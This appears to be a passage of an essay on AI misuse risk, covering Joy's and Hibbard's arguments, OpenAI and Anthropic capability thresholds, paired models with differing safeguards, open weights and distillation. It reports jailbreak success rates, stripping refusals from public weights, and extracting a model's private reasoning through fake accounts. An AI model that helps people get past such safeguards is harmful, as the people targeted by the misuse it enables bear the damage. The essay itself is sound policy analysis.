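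Joy also considered what might happen if people kept control of intelligent machines. He quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, whose crimes he condemned but whose reasoning there he thought had some merit. In Kaczynski's scenario, a tiny elite controls large machines that never disobey. Because the elite no longer needs anyone else's work, it might exterminate everybody else, or keep them comfortable but no freer than domestic animals.

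Joy concluded that people should relinquish the most dangerous technologies, which meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He rejected defensive shields because he thought they would be at least as dangerous as the threats they countered. A nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere, for example, might attack the biosphere itself. His best precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons. Such weapons took enormous effort to create, but others could then copy them easily, so developing them would have made the country less secure.

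The same is true of AI models, which are expensive to train and cheap to copy. But the precedent is less helpful than Joy hoped, because biological weapons have little commercial use and AI has a great deal. He admitted that the new technologies do not divide clearly into military and commercial ones, so inspectors would have to check businesses on an unprecedented scale. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply on Extropy.org that May, called his thoughts about relinquishment unrealistic. Joy himself wrote that ideas "can't be put back in a box", which is a good reason to act early but also means that relinquishment can do little once the knowledge has spread.

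Hibbard thought prohibition would fail because people would want the benefits of AI, and nobody could stop outlaw projects without halting technology worldwide. He attributed the policy of no regulation to the Singularity Institute and most SL4 members, and put the probability that it would lead to unsafe AI close to 1, though he did not calculate this figure. That left regulation, under which he expected illegal projects to struggle because they would have to hide large computers and expert designers. He had no firm answer for countries that refused to regulate, but hoped the world would be more cooperative by then.

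Regulation would also need time to work. Goertzel pointed out that Hibbard's safeguards suited a gradual takeoff, while much of the institute's advice was meant for an abrupt one. Hibbard expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity.

Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would help. Three days later, Hibbard proposed that any machine that could learn and perform at least N operations a second must start with human happiness as its only value. He guessed that N might be 10^15. The strict version would allow only a government project to build such machines, with exemptions for mundane uses. The looser version would also allow the government to license private projects and put inspectors on their design teams.

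Hibbard saw that somebody might reach human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations a second, a ten-thousandth of his limit of 10^15. Progress in hardware was also a problem for the limit. A single Nvidia H100, an AI chip released in 2022, can perform about 10^15 low-precision operations a second. Computing power is relatively easy to check, but it is only a rough guide to what a system can do.

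### Thresholds based on capability

Leading developers now test for dangerous capabilities directly. OpenAI first published its rules, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. As Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains, OpenAI uses them to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

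- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, and paused any work on it that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra the first model to reach the level.

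The same announcement called Astra OpenAI's "most aligned model to date", yet OpenAI tightened its controls to guard against malicious users as well as unauthorised actions by the model itself. A model that does only what it is told is still dangerous if it follows harmful instructions.

Training a model to refuse helps, but not enough to prevent misuse. In tests with requests designed to get round refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and Sol 59%. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses automatic filters, monitors accounts for misuse and limits who can use Astra's most advanced hacking skills.

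Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and then use, known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new weapons of this kind. Both definitions concern what people could do with the model, regardless of how it tends to behave on its own.

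To measure this, testers often used a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, without its usual safeguards. It was close to the obedient AI in Hibbard's argument, although it still occasionally refused requests. Biology experts rated its usefulness at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means help comparable to a world-leading expert's. It produced few original ideas, and some of its mistakes took expertise to notice. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, but treated it as having reached CB-1 and restricted its help with advanced biology research.

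These rules only partly address Hibbard's concern. They protect against customers, thieves and the model itself, but the company sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. They protect much less against an owner who wants to misuse the AI, because the owner can change them.

### The same model with different safeguards

Anthropic's 2026 releases are evidence that a model can be more dangerous in some people's hands than in others'. In June, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. When users asked Fable for help with certain risky subjects, the system passed the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)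 reports that Opus lacked the reasoning ability to complete these requests.

Anthropic did the same in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights, or parameters. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, people can use Fable to find flaws in software but not to develop ways of exploiting them. By late November, Anthropic had released another such pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

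Safeguards and restricted access can each reduce the danger, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a million people use Fable, and one in 100,000 wants to do serious harm with it. If the safeguards stop 95% of these ten people, an average of 0.5 get the help they want. Suppose also that 1,000 vetted people use Mythos without safeguards, and one in 10,000 has such intentions. On average, 0.1 of them get help. Mythos is then the safer release, even without safeguards, because so few people have access.

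The safeguards make Fable 5.1 less useful. It scored 55.8% on a programming benchmark on which Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, and the filters still block some harmless work. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity way round the safeguards when it released Fable 5.1, but someone may still find one.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can also withdraw it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a period when Mythos 5 was unavailable and a later notice that export controls had been lifted and that some US organisations had regained access with the government's approval. Governments can therefore regulate access to a model as Hibbard wanted, at least while only the company holds its weights.

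### When the weights are public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run them. Users can leave out the developer's filters and train the model to stop refusing. The developer cannot monitor private copies or recall them. In the example above, all ten malicious people would get the help they wanted, twenty times as many as with the safeguards.

Restricting the best models may therefore only delay the spread of their abilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by about four months. If that gap held for hacking, an open model with Astra's skills would appear around the start of 2027. The gap might be longer for a particular skill, especially if developers deliberately left it out of their open models. But if Hibbard is right that powerful organisations will obtain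 the important algorithms, no single company can probably delay the others for long.

A capability can also spread even when the weights stay private. In distillation, people train another model to imitate an advanced one, often using thousands of fake accounts to collect its answers. They can then release the new model without adequate safeguards. Anthropic made this harder with Fable 5.1, for instance by stopping new accounts from using a known trick to extract the model's private reasoning. Anthropic also protects its weights against theft, because a thief could remove the safeguards, as anyone can with an open model they've downloaded.

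### Using the capability for defence

Greater capability can reduce the danger if defenders use it first. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the same advances can strengthen defences and help attackers work much faster. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra used two previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers. An attacker can't use a flaw against a computer that has a working fix, even with the help of an open model. Anthropic extended Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

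A four-month lead could therefore be valuable. Suppose defenders use it to find and fix 800 of 1,000 flaws, and each fix reaches three-quarters of the affected computers. They will have closed 60% of the openings before attackers get an equally good model. The other 40% will remain, so slow updates could waste much of the lead. A list of unfixed flaws would also help an attacker who stole it, which is a milder form of Joy's objection to shields.

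Biology may give defenders less of an advantage than software does. Anthropic asked teams of biologists and AI experts to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from those of other biologists, and seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. This is encouraging for defence, but Anthropic ran the exercise partly to learn whether AI could replace rare experts, which would also help somebody making a weapon. Resistant crops also take years to breed and test, while a software company can send out a fix in days.

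### Which reading misuse supports

The possibility of misuse supports the weak reading even if developers completely solve the problem of disposition. A powerful, obedient AI could do great harm because an owner or user might tell it to.

The default reading also requires that somebody would misuse the AI on a large enough scale if nobody took special care. That is plausible for serious cyberattacks if millions of people can use a model like Astra without safeguards. It is less certain for a biological catastrophe, because experts still found important gaps in the help that Mythos 5.1 gave them.

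The possibility of misuse does not show that a powerful AI must be dangerous. The same weights can pose very different risks depending on who has access to them and what filters those users face. Even after a developer publishes weights and loses control of them, other people can reduce the risk by fixing software, screening orders for dangerous materials and preparing for attacks.
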